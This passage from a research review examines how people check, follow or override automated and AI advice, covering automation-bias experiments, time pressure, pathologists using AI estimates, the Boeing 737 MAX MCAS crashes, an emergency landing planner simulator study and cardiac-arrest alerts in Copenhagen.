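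Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to the whole idea of complacency in 2000. They argued that a missed failure doesn't show that someone monitored too little. To show that, researchers would have to calculate how often an ideal operator would check each part of the system, given how often it fails, and then find that the person checked less often. Most experiments don't include such a standard. The aided students in the 80-student experiment are easier to criticise, because they knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong, and the correct reading was on the same screen as the wrong instruction.

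The attentional account also predicts that people will check a better aid less often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) that found this pattern in experiments comparing constantly accurate automation with automation of varying accuracy. Improving an emergency planner's ranking will therefore reduce the number of bad recommendations but may also reduce the share of them that crews catch.

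### Checking and still getting it wrong

A person might follow a false instruction without looking at the gauges, or look at them and believe the computer instead. The difference matters for design because putting the contrary evidence in front of people would solve the first problem but would not be enough to solve the second.

Skitka tried to separate the two explanations by giving people all the evidence at once. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft and had heard a loud bang. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, and the stated reliability of each source varied. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. The students mostly followed whichever source they had been told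 was more reliable.

Two further studies, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, also found no general preference for the computer. When one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, participants generally favoured acting. In the reactor study, students tended to follow whichever source recommended a shutdown, whether it was the computer or the gauges. This tendency was stronger when wrongly doing nothing could release radioactivity. The false fire message also recommended an action, so a preference for action may have contributed to the shutdowns that followed it.

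Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to check for contrary evidence. The scenarios only partly support this, because the students had no time limit and read the contrary evidence in a paragraph that gave its reliability as a percentage. No cockpit presents a conflict so clearly, and people may weigh evidence less calmly when an alarm is sounding.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, such as an oxygen valve, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. The readings needed to confirm it were hidden until the student clicked on them, so the researchers could see what each student had checked. Each reading stayed visible for ten seconds, and two to four were enough to verify most diagnoses.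 The students had other duties at the same time, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

In earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 21 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings that would have exposed it, which fits Skitka's conclusion. But a minority had opened everything they needed and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Manzey and colleagues concluded from their own second experiment that people can make a commission error in three ways:

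- They check too little. A crew might look at the runway length but never ask about the surface.
- They see the contrary evidence and discount it. The crew hears the tower report slush but assumes that the planner has already allowed for it.
- They look at the evidence without taking it in. The first officer reads "slush" aloud, and neither pilot connects it with the landing distance.

The last of these resembles a driver looking straight at a motorcycle and pulling out in front of it. It also makes the glass-cockpit pilots' false memories less surprising, since people who expect to see a confirming sign may not notice that it is missing.

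One failure by the aid affected the students' use of it more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

### Advice on what to do

An operator given a diagnosis must still decide what to do, while a recommendation also supplies the action. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two in a simulator study of aircraft icing. Ice on the wing or the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, can cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall need nearly opposite recoveries. To recover from a wing stall, the pilot pushes the nose down and adds power. A tailplane stall requires pulling back, and adding power can make it worse.

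Sarter and Schroeder gave some pilots a status display, which showed where the ice was, and others a command display, which also recommended actions. Pilots made considerably more correct decisions and responses with accurate displays than in a baseline condition with no display. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid at all, mainly because they followed the display although they could feel from the aircraft's motion and controls that it was mistaken. Manzey and colleagues' account of the study notes that the command display's errors did more harm. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the safer choice where an aid can't be perfectly reliable.

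The status display could still mislead pilots, because a pilot who believes a false report of tailplane ice can choose the wrong recovery even when no one recommends it. The Hanover experiment showed the same weakness in a diversion planner, where a red mark on one runway led pilots to go elsewhere although the planner recommended nothing.

Researchers describe this as a difference in degree of automation. An aid has a higher degree if it does more of the work within one of the four stages of a task or extends to later stages. A ranked list of airports has a higher degree than an unranked table of their weather, and a system that also flies to the chosen airport has a higher degree still.

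In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 students into four groups. The first group had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, the second had one that also listed actions for the student to carry out, and the third had one that performed the actions once the student confirmed. The fourth group worked without an aid. While the aid worked, more automation improved performance and reduced workload. After it failed completely, students who had used the most automated version had trouble returning to manual control, but they were no more prone to automation bias than the others.

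That result seems to conflict with the icing study, possibly because all three aids gave a diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis could mislead every aided group at the first step. With 56 students in four groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

Other results are mixed. In an experiment on military command decisions by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), wrong advice harmed decisions most when the aid recommended a single best option. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people checked diagnoses more when the aid would act unless they vetoed it. But this version, the most automated one they tested, gave people a fixed period to veto, so they may have checked more because they had guaranteed time.

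Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. These losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. An emergency planner that ranks responses carries more of this risk because it helps select the action.

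Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged this conclusion in 2019. They doubted that the trade-off, found mostly in experiments with simplified tasks, would appear in complex work. When they tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator, they did not find it. Operators in a real control room have procedures, colleagues and many sources of information, any of which might keep them involved when the automation does more.

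Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. They objected to the type of automation it used, its lack of a measure of routine performance, and the way it assessed operators' understanding. They also thought it might have had too few participants to detect the effect, and pointed out that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support.

The reply is persuasive about that one study, since failing to find an effect in a small sample is weak evidence that there isn't one. It doesn't answer the broader complaint, because 18 mostly simplified experiments can produce consistent results that don't hold in a control room. The icing study gives some slight support for applying the results to cockpits, because it used pilots on a flying task and found the predicted difference.

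### Does expertise protect, and does AI advice differ?

Nearly all the airline pilots in the glass-cockpit study followed the false fire message, so flying experience is not enough to keep pilots from acting on a false alert. Most of this research is more than ten years old, though, and today's operators may have used AI tools for years and formed firm opinions about when those tools fail.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail of each pictured aircraft whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

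In rounds with AI advice where the aircraft's features were clear enough to check, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds with correct advice, where nobody could make this error. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

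The authors suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler possibility is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, whereas the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who can't tell whose aircraft it is have more reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets earned a small amount of course credit for taking part.

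The study classed 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's as the other kind of error, rejecting correct advice. But the totals are close to the number of all the clearer rounds with AI advice, so they appear to include rounds in which the first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. These figures are therefore weak evidence that either group distrusted the AI.

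The cadets switched almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. This gives some reason to think the older findings about computers will also hold for AI, at least where people judge an adviser by its track record.

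The experiment tested the label "AI" more than any actual AI system. The advice was a one-word identification that the experimenters had randomised, so it was no more reliable than a coin toss. A modern AI adviser might be right almost every time and give a fluent explanation even when it is wrong. Either could make people check its advice less.

Wrong advice was also easier to resist than it would be in many cockpits, because every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice and so had their own opinion to compare with it. The glass-cockpit pilots had no view about an engine fire before the message appeared, and a crew that opens a ranked list of landing options as soon as something breaks may not yet have a view about where to land.

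## What does time pressure do to checking and override?

Time pressure usually makes people rely more on automated advice, and it also worsens their own judgement. Hurried operators can do better than unhurried ones when the advice is nearly always right, because they stop rejecting correct answers, but they do worse when it is often wrong. Some experiments have not found this pattern, and they suggest when an operator under pressure will still check the advice.

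### The time budget

An operator's time budget is the time available to notice a problem, check the recommendation, choose and act before the best option disappears.

Suppose a fault forces an aircraft to land within 15 minutes and the best runway is nine minutes away, so the crew has six minutes to spare. They take 30 seconds to notice the fault, two minutes to steady the aircraft and start the checklist, two minutes to check the planner's top option, 30 seconds to choose and 30 seconds to enter the route. This takes five and a half minutes in total, so they have just enough time for the check.

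The check fits in the available time only if the aircraft gets no farther from the runway in the meantime, for example because the crew is circling. If the aircraft is flying directly away, each minute uses up two, because the crew needs another minute to fly back. The crew then has only three minutes, even ignoring the turn, which isn't enough to finish the check. A crew that turns towards the top-ranked runway first and checks it on the way has much more time, provided the turn doesn't put the second-ranked runway out of reach.

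Delay can also change the ranking of airports. At 420 knots an aircraft covers seven nautical miles a minute, so a four-minute check moves it 28 miles. Suppose that when an engine fails, one airport is 20 miles behind the aircraft and another is 50 miles ahead. Four minutes later, the first is 48 miles behind and the second is 22 miles ahead. A crew that spent those minutes confirming that the first airport was closer would finish after the second had become closer. One of the ELP crews deliberated for so long that the planner's original right turn was no longer practical.

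Checking therefore has a cost even when the recommendation is right. A check is worth making if

*p* × *k* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *k* is the chance that the check will reveal this in time, *h* is the extra risk of a crash from following a wrong recommendation, and *c* is the extra risk from the delay. Suppose the planner is wrong once in 50 emergencies, the check catches 80 percent of its errors, and following a wrong recommendation adds 20 percentage points to the risk of a crash. The check then removes 0.32 points of risk on average. With a slow fuel leak, where the delay might add 0.1 points, the crew should check. With a fire on board, where it might add a full point, they should accept the recommendation and go. But if the planner were wrong once in ten emergencies, the check would remove 1.6 points and be worth making even during the fire.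 A crew can't do this sum in the cockpit, and nobody may know the planner's error rate in rare emergencies.

Working out what is wrong can take all the time available. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the ocean about four minutes and 23 seconds later. Vidulich and Tsang (2016), in *Expert Performance and Time Pressure*, quote the French investigators' conclusion that the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings. Even much simpler situations take time to understand. Lu, Happee and de Winter, who study automated driving, cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness of the situation.

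Pilots can also be given less time because the tool is fast. In *Effects of Modes of Cockpit Automation on Pilot Performance and Workload* (Gil, Kaber and colleagues, 2012), airline pilots in a simulator had to reject an unsuitable arrival route and arrange a new one before they reached a radio beacon. When pilots had to pick waypoints and calculate the fuel themselves, they started 80 or 60 nautical miles from the beacon. When they chose between complete routes, they started 27 or 20 miles away, and when the tool proposed the best route, they started 13 or 10 miles away. At seven miles a minute, they would have about 11 minutes from the farthest start and about a minute and a half from the nearest.

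The researchers set these distances with advice from expert pilots, which was a reasonable way to compare workload between tools. But if an airline also expects quicker decisions because it bought a quicker planner, its pilots get no extra time to check the planner's output.

Operators who save time may not spend it on checking. In *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration* (Marquez and Cummings, 2008), participants planned walking routes across the Moon. When the computer calculated most of the path, they finished a minute and a half sooner on average, and their routes were within a few percent of the best possible. However, they understood the situation less well and showed signs of automation bias.

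### What hurry does to an expert's judgement

An operator who rejects a planner's advice needs a better alternative, and even the best experts make worse choices when short of time. Vidulich and Tsang compared the play of 13 chess grandmasters in two events at the same tournament in 1999. Players in major events at the standard pace traditionally had two and a half hours for their first 40 moves, or nearly four minutes a move, while blitz players may have only five minutes for the entire game.

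A chess program measured how much worse each move was than the best one available. The average error per move rose from about 0.18 in the standard games to 0.41 in the blitz games, on the program's scale. All 13 players did worse, including Garry Kasparov. An earlier comparison by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) found no difference between blitz and standard games, but it included only six players and relied on a grandmaster's ratings of their moves.

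Pilots have to gather many of the facts they need. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2007), Mosier, Sethi and colleagues had professional pilots diagnose aircraft problems on a computer, some of which involved conflicting information. Pilots under time pressure looked at less of the information and diagnosed the problems less accurately. Both effects were worse when the information conflicted.

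This is a serious problem for override, because a conflict between sources is often the only sign that a recommendation is wrong.

### Replanning a route in 20 seconds

*Interaction of automation and time pressure in a route replanning task* (Ren, Johnson and colleagues, 2002) describes two experiments at MIT that varied both the time limit and the amount of automated help. Participants saw a route on a computer screen and, when the displayed environment suddenly changed, had to move the waypoints before time ran out. The new route had to avoid threats, reach its targets at an acceptable time and leave enough fuel. Among routes that met these requirements, the better ones spent less time in hazardous areas and kept closer to the planned arrival times.

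Participants worked with one of four levels of help:

- **None:** they changed the route by themselves.
- **Hazard aid:** the computer proposed a route that reduced exposure to hazards, but it could arrive at the wrong time or use too much fuel.
- **Constraint aid:** the proposed route met the time and fuel limits, but it could pass through hazards.
- **Full aid:** the route did both, although it wasn't the best possible.

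Each experiment had four time limits, from 20 to 55 seconds in one and from 20 to 125 seconds in the other. According to Marquez and Cummings, full aid helped most when participants had less than 30 seconds. With so little time, an acceptable ready-made route was better than a good one they couldn't finish. The advantage mostly shrank as the limit grew, but at about one minute participants did worse with more help.

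The two partial aids led to more routing errors than either full aid or no aid, probably because a partial aid produces a route that looks finished but the operator must still find and correct what it left out. The planner in the Hanover experiment was partial in this sense, because it accounted for weather and fuel but not for the other diverted flights.

Participants with full aid were reluctant to change the proposed route even when they could have improved it considerably. This is a mild form of overreliance, since the route was always acceptable. The experiments don't show whether people would have caught a dangerous route in either 20 or 125 seconds.

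### When hurried operators do better

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked participants to look for targets in a simulated drone task while an automated aid gave its own diagnosis. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants depended on the aid more when they had less time, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

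The benefit is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an operator finds the right answer 75 percent of the time without help, follows the aid on some trials chosen at random, and uses their own judgement on the rest. If *f* is the share of trials on which the operator follows the aid and *r* is the aid's accuracy, the overall accuracy is

*f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × 0.75

| Share of trials following the aid | Aid right 95% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
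|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87% | 66% |
| 90% | 93% | 61.5% |

Time pressure that raises the share from 60 to 90 percent therefore improves results with the good aid and worsens them with the bad one. In practice, time pressure would also lower the operator's own accuracy, so following a good aid would help even more.

In this model the operator can never do better than a good aid working alone. But Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, report that in earlier research hurried operators matched or outperformed the aid, while operators with enough time often ignored it and did worse than it would have done alone. To outperform the aid, operators must reject its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, so at least some apparently could still do this when hurried.

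Tunstall and Rice ran an experiment that varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure was useful mainly for difficult targets. When a target is easy to find, an operator can check the aid's answer at a glance and gains less by following it blindly.

These results don't justify following an emergency planner without checking. As with the monitoring aid in Skitka's experiment, a better average score may not make up for a rare failure that destroys an aircraft. The results are stronger evidence that more time doesn't always help people use advice well, since they can use it to talk themselves out of a correct answer.

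### Studies that found no benefit

Rieger and Manzey (2022) tested the same idea with luggage X-rays in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure* and found no such benefit. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with a less reliable one.

In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before the person inspected the image, and the shorter time limit harmed performance with or without the aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection but before the final decision, and the shorter limit harmed only the people who worked alone. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

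The second arrangement may have worked better because people already knew how unsure they were when the aid's advice arrived. Someone who has searched a suitcase for 4.5 seconds and seen nothing clear has a reason to accept a good aid's warning. If the warning comes first, they must use the same few seconds to search the image and decide whether to believe the aid.

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied a planning task with a longer time limit. Sixteen participants, mostly MIT students, matched missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or use a program whose plans always satisfied the fixed rules but were usually not the best. Participants had five minutes in both the calm and pressured versions, but in the pressured version new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving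 a minute and a half to replan.

The odds of people calling on the program were twice as high under time pressure (95 percent interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance didn't differ significantly, nor did the usual sequences in which people browsed, selected and evaluated matches.

The researchers attribute the extra calls to time pressure, but participants in the pressured version also had to make a second plan, which is a reason to call on the program again even without a deadline. A third version with new orders but plenty of time would have separated the two explanations. More calls also don't necessarily mean that participants accepted more of the program's answers.

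Participants' comments afterwards are more informative. Several realised that they should have used the program after the orders changed, but they had felt too pressured to think of it. Others had refused to use it because they knew its plans weren't optimal, and they seemed to struggle most with the change. The best performer in the pressured version trusted the program to make a new plan, which left enough time for a small, useful override, changing the assignment of one pair of missiles.

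### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Rice and colleagues measured how much people depended on the aid's diagnoses, Boussemart and colleagues counted requests for help, and Ren and colleagues measured how willing people were to change a proposed route. A hurried operator could both ask for help more often and edit the result more.

The aid's reliability also matters, but mainly if the operator has been able to learn it. In an experiment with many trials, people can discover that an aid is nearly always right and stop checking it when time is short. A pilot may see an emergency planner's advice in a real emergency only once in a career, so any trust in it has to come from training or the manufacturer's claims.

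Hurry has less effect on whether people follow advice that is easy to check, because they can often finish the check in time. When the check is hard, a hurried operator has to choose between the aid and a guess, and people often choose the aid. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) suggests this is because demanding conditions leave people fewer mental resources for deciding whether to rely on the aid, so they decide by intuition. Intuition doesn't always favour the computer, though. Some of the missile planners distrusted the program from the start and stayed with their manual methods.

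Rieger and Manzey's two experiments may have had different results because people in the second could form their own view before the advice arrived. People could also do this in the aircraft-identification study by Kahn and colleagues.

Emergency planners combine the less favourable conditions: the list appears before the crew has worked out a plan, checking it can take minutes, and the crew may not know from experience how often it is right. Time pressure will therefore probably make crews rely more on such a planner, but we can't estimate how much more from any of these experiments.

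### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with a working AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

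The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common genetic test. They recorded automation bias when an expert's first estimate, made alone, was correct, but the AI's estimate was wrong and the expert's second estimate was also wrong.

| Measure | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
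| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct estimates that became wrong with wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Reliance here means how far an expert moved towards the AI's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between the two. An expert who first estimated 20 percent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. The increase from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant (p = 0.017) but small. If the two estimates were 20 points apart, the expert would move about 11 points towards the AI instead of 10.

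Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in about 7 percent of all aided estimates, both with and without the countdown. With only 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made the errors more severe rather than more frequent. The difference in severity was eight points, but individual errors varied by around 20, so with such small groups it could be chance.

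The 7 percent figure may also overstate the AI's effect. People's estimates vary from week to week, so an expert who said 27 percent the first time might say 23 the second time without any advice. Asking some of the experts to repeat the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

The AI improved the experts' average accuracy, but when they crossed the 25 percent line in the AI's direction, they were wrong 38 times and right 29 times. Average accuracy can improve while decisions near an important threshold get worse. Many emergency decisions depend on a threshold, for example whether a runway is long enough.

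The task is very unlike an emergency. The image stays still while the pathologist looks at it, and all the evidence is on the screen. Pathologists normally make this estimate quickly by eye, so ten seconds is close to their usual practice. They had no other work at the same time, and a late answer harmed nobody. The experiment gives some evidence that time pressure increases experts' reliance on a modern AI, but it can't show whether a crew with smoke in the cabin would call the tower.

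### Assumed and actual reaction times in the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers have to make assumptions about how quickly pilots will recognise and counter a fault. Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAXs showed that one such assumption was badly wrong. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

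On both flights, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It did this whenever a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor was wrong. The pilots had to override an action already under way, rather than ignore a recommendation.

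The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumptions in a September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, pull back on the control column and immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on it. If the movement continued, Boeing also expected them to follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric trim. It therefore classified an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

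According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they hadn't reproduced the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS, so the test pilots didn't face the other warnings that the failure would cause. Soon after take-off on the accident flights, the faulty sensor made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Each of these problems has its own possible causes and procedure, and the crews had to deal with them before MCAS first moved the stabiliser.

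The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches on his control column. Each time he stopped trimming, MCAS could act again five seconds later. Neither pilot switched off the electric trim, and their manual didn't mention MCAS. They had about 12 minutes from take-off to the crash, far more than four seconds, but they lacked an explanation for everything that was happening. The previous day, another crew in the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

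Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told pilots which procedure to use before the Ethiopian flight. According to the timeline in the preliminary accident report, the first officer called for the trim cut-out switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. This was quick for a crew facing several alarms at once, but almost nine times the assumed four seconds. By then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down and the aircraft was flying very fast, with the engines still at take-off thrust. The pilots couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They seem to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

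An assumed reaction time has to hold for the range of pilots who will fly the aircraft, so it must allow for differences in skill and training. The NTSB found that three crews who faced the fault, including the earlier Lion Air crew that survived, had not responded as Boeing assumed.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, accounting for all the alerts pilots might face at once, and to require the same for other airliners whose safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to work with human-factors experts on better methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures, and then to add those methods to its certification rules. Other recommendations included standards for diagnostic tools that would show pilots more clearly which failure to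 deal with first.

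## How often do operators reject advice that was right?

Operators reject sound advice often enough to matter, but no study gives a reliable rate for emergency planners. When crews tested the ELP in a simulator, several chose a runway it had ranked low, and almost all who tried to land there crashed. The largest set of figures from real flights is for the collision avoidance system, where European pilots correctly followed between 38 and 55 percent of commands, depending on how researchers defined "followed".

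### Five crews and three aids

In the 2010 experiment, Meuleau and colleagues hired five crews of current or recently retired airline pilots for two days each. The scenarios combined three regions, two flight plans in each region, two kinds of weather (overcast, or thunderstorms with low cloud) and three kinds of damage (to the tail fin, the horizontal stabiliser or the left wing). This made 36 scenarios, and a crew could face each of them with one of three aids:

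- **Nearest airports:** a plain list of nearby airports, grouped by runway length.
- **Ranked airports:** runways ranked by the ELP's risk model, without a route and without considering the weather on the way.
- **The full ELP:** ranked runways, each with a route.

Each crew flew 16 combinations of scenario and aid. Each run began in cruise, and the damage came one to three minutes later. The crew then chose a landing site and usually kept flying until they touched down or lost control, which took 35 to 40 minutes in all. When time was short, the researchers stopped the run once the crew had decided.

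The researchers had expected the ELP to help when either the weather or the damage was severe, but it helped only when the weather was severe. In mild weather a large airport nearby usually had the best runway, and pilots found it just as well with the plain list. In bad weather they had to look up one airport after another to find acceptable conditions. In a few of the hardest cases this took more than 20 minutes with the plain list, compared with four or five minutes with the ELP. An airliner at 420 knots covers 140 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a crew that took that long could fly past several airports where it could have landed.

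Severe damage did not increase the ELP's advantage. The researchers suspected that the adaptive controller steadied the aircraft so well that crews had time to compare airports by hand. Pilots preferred the ELP in all conditions, even in mild weather, where it had no measurable benefit.

### The long runway at Colorado Springs

Some crews who liked the planner still chose the long, snowy runway at Colorado Springs over the planner's top-ranked runway. Visibility at Colorado Springs was one mile, and a strong wind blew at 70 degrees to the runway. The top-ranked runway was shorter but had good visibility and a strong headwind.

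The crews that chose Colorado Springs seem to have followed the familiar rule of thumb that a fast aircraft needs a long runway. A simple calculation shows why the rule is tempting. Suppose the damaged aircraft must fly its approach at 180 knots, the wind is 30 knots at both airports, and it needs 40 feet of runway for each knot of groundspeed.

| | Colorado Springs | Top-ranked runway |
|---|---|---|
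| Headwind | 10 knots | 30 knots |
| Crosswind | 28 knots | 0 knots |
| Runway needed | 6,800 feet | 6,000 feet |
| Runway available | 13,000 feet | 7,000 feet |
| Spare runway | 6,200 feet | 1,000 feet |

Judging a runway by its spare length works in ordinary flying because an undamaged aircraft can handle considerable crosswind. A damaged aircraft may not be able to hold its line in a 28-knot crosswind, and spare runway doesn't help a crew that loses control before reaching it. The crews were right if spare runway is the only criterion.

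One crew with a damaged horizontal stabiliser considered the same rule and decided against it. They were tempted by the long runways at Colorado Springs and Cannon Air Force Base, but chose a shorter, higher-ranked runway at Clovis, New Mexico, because the wind blew straight down it.

The researchers later found faults in how their risk model weighted crosswind and touchdown speed. Correcting either fault would count against a runway with a strong crosswind and little headwind, so the low ranking of Colorado Springs looks, if anything, more justified.

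### How far to trust the ELP results

The researchers had good reason to call many of their results anecdotal. Five crews flew 16 runs each, for a total of 80, but there were 108 possible combinations of scenario and aid, so most combinations were tested once at most.

Over the course of the study, the crews got to know the airports and became better at handling each kind of damage, so the researchers varied the order of scenarios between crews. On the second afternoon, some tired crews crashed in the easier scenarios. Pilots who had flown fast military aircraft did much better at the high-speed landings that two of the three damage types required. Fatigue or inexperience, as well as the choice of runway, could therefore have contributed to a crash at Colorado Springs.

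The study also doesn't show how many of these crews rejected advice. The researchers write that crews chose Colorado Springs "even though it was ranked low", which implies that some saw the ranking. But they don't report the choices separately for each aid, and crews with the plain list had no ranking to reject. That list grouped airports by runway length, which may have drawn attention to the longest runway.

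The researchers said that if they repeated the experiment, they would first have pilots fly approaches to many airports they had not chosen themselves. This would test whether the risk model ranked the runways correctly before anyone used it to judge the pilots.

The experiment planted no errors in the planner's advice, so a crew that accepted every top option without checking it would probably have done well. For that reason, the results can't be used to argue that crews should defer to the planner. They are evidence that crews who are given a choice may reject good advice, but the experiment could not measure the risk of crews accepting bad advice.

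### When the plan is unlike the pilot's own

Pilots disagreed with the ELP's routes as well as its choice of runways. They tended to want a gentler turn onto the final approach and a longer straight stretch before landing, especially when the aircraft was hard to control. The researchers agreed with the pilots, because flying near the ground demands more precision and the planner's routes did not allow for that.

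An unfamiliar plan may therefore be better than the pilot's own, or it may show that the planner lacks some piece of flying knowledge, and the pilot cannot tell which from its unfamiliarity alone. The pilots' habits misled them at Colorado Springs but were sound on the final approach. Researchers who counted every deviation from the ELP's proposal as underreliance would have recorded some good flying as error.

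### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

People also reject sound advice because similar advice has been wrong before. This can happen even with a very accurate warning system if the event it warns of is rare.

Suppose an alert detects 99 percent of events and goes off in only 1 percent of cases without one, and that the event occurs once in 1,000 cases. In 100,000 cases the counts would be:

| | Event | No event |
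|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 999 |
| No alert | 1 | 98,901 |

The alert sounds 1,098 times and is right 99 times, or about 9 percent of the time. In general, the share of alerts that are right is

*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is how often the event occurs (its base rate), *d* is the share of events the alert detects, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. With an event this rare, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent before half of the alerts were right. Detecting the last 1 percent of events would barely help.

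An operator who has seen ten false alarms for every real one is right to think that the next alert will probably be false, but it still deserves attention. The alert raises the chance of an event from 0.1 percent to 9 percent, which would justify a quick check of almost anything dangerous.

The base rate also depends on when the system operates. If the same alert ran only in situations where one case in ten was a real event, about 92 percent of its warnings would be right. A crew usually opens a ranked list of runways after something has already broken, so there is less reason to expect many false alarms from it than from a warning that runs on every flight. A planner that gives hints throughout normal flight, like the continuous version in the Hanover experiment, is more prone to false alarms.

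### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Emergency call-takers in Copenhagen have worked with an alert of this kind. A machine-learning model analyses calls and estimates, second by second, the chance that the patient's heart has stopped. If the estimate passes a threshold, a conspicuous warning can appear on the call-taker's screen. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of these warnings that ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019.

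The model processed 169,049 calls, about 0.7 percent of which involved a confirmed cardiac arrest. It detected 85.0 percent of the arrests and gave a false alarm on 2.6 percent of the other calls. From those figures, the formula gives 17.8 percent as the share of the model's alerts that were right, which matches what the researchers measured. The call-takers, most of them nurses, detected only 77.5 percent of the arrests, but they were right 55.8 percent of the time when they suspected one.

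In the trial, a computer randomly showed or suppressed each alert. Call-takers were free to ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately. After exclusions, the main comparison covered 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests.

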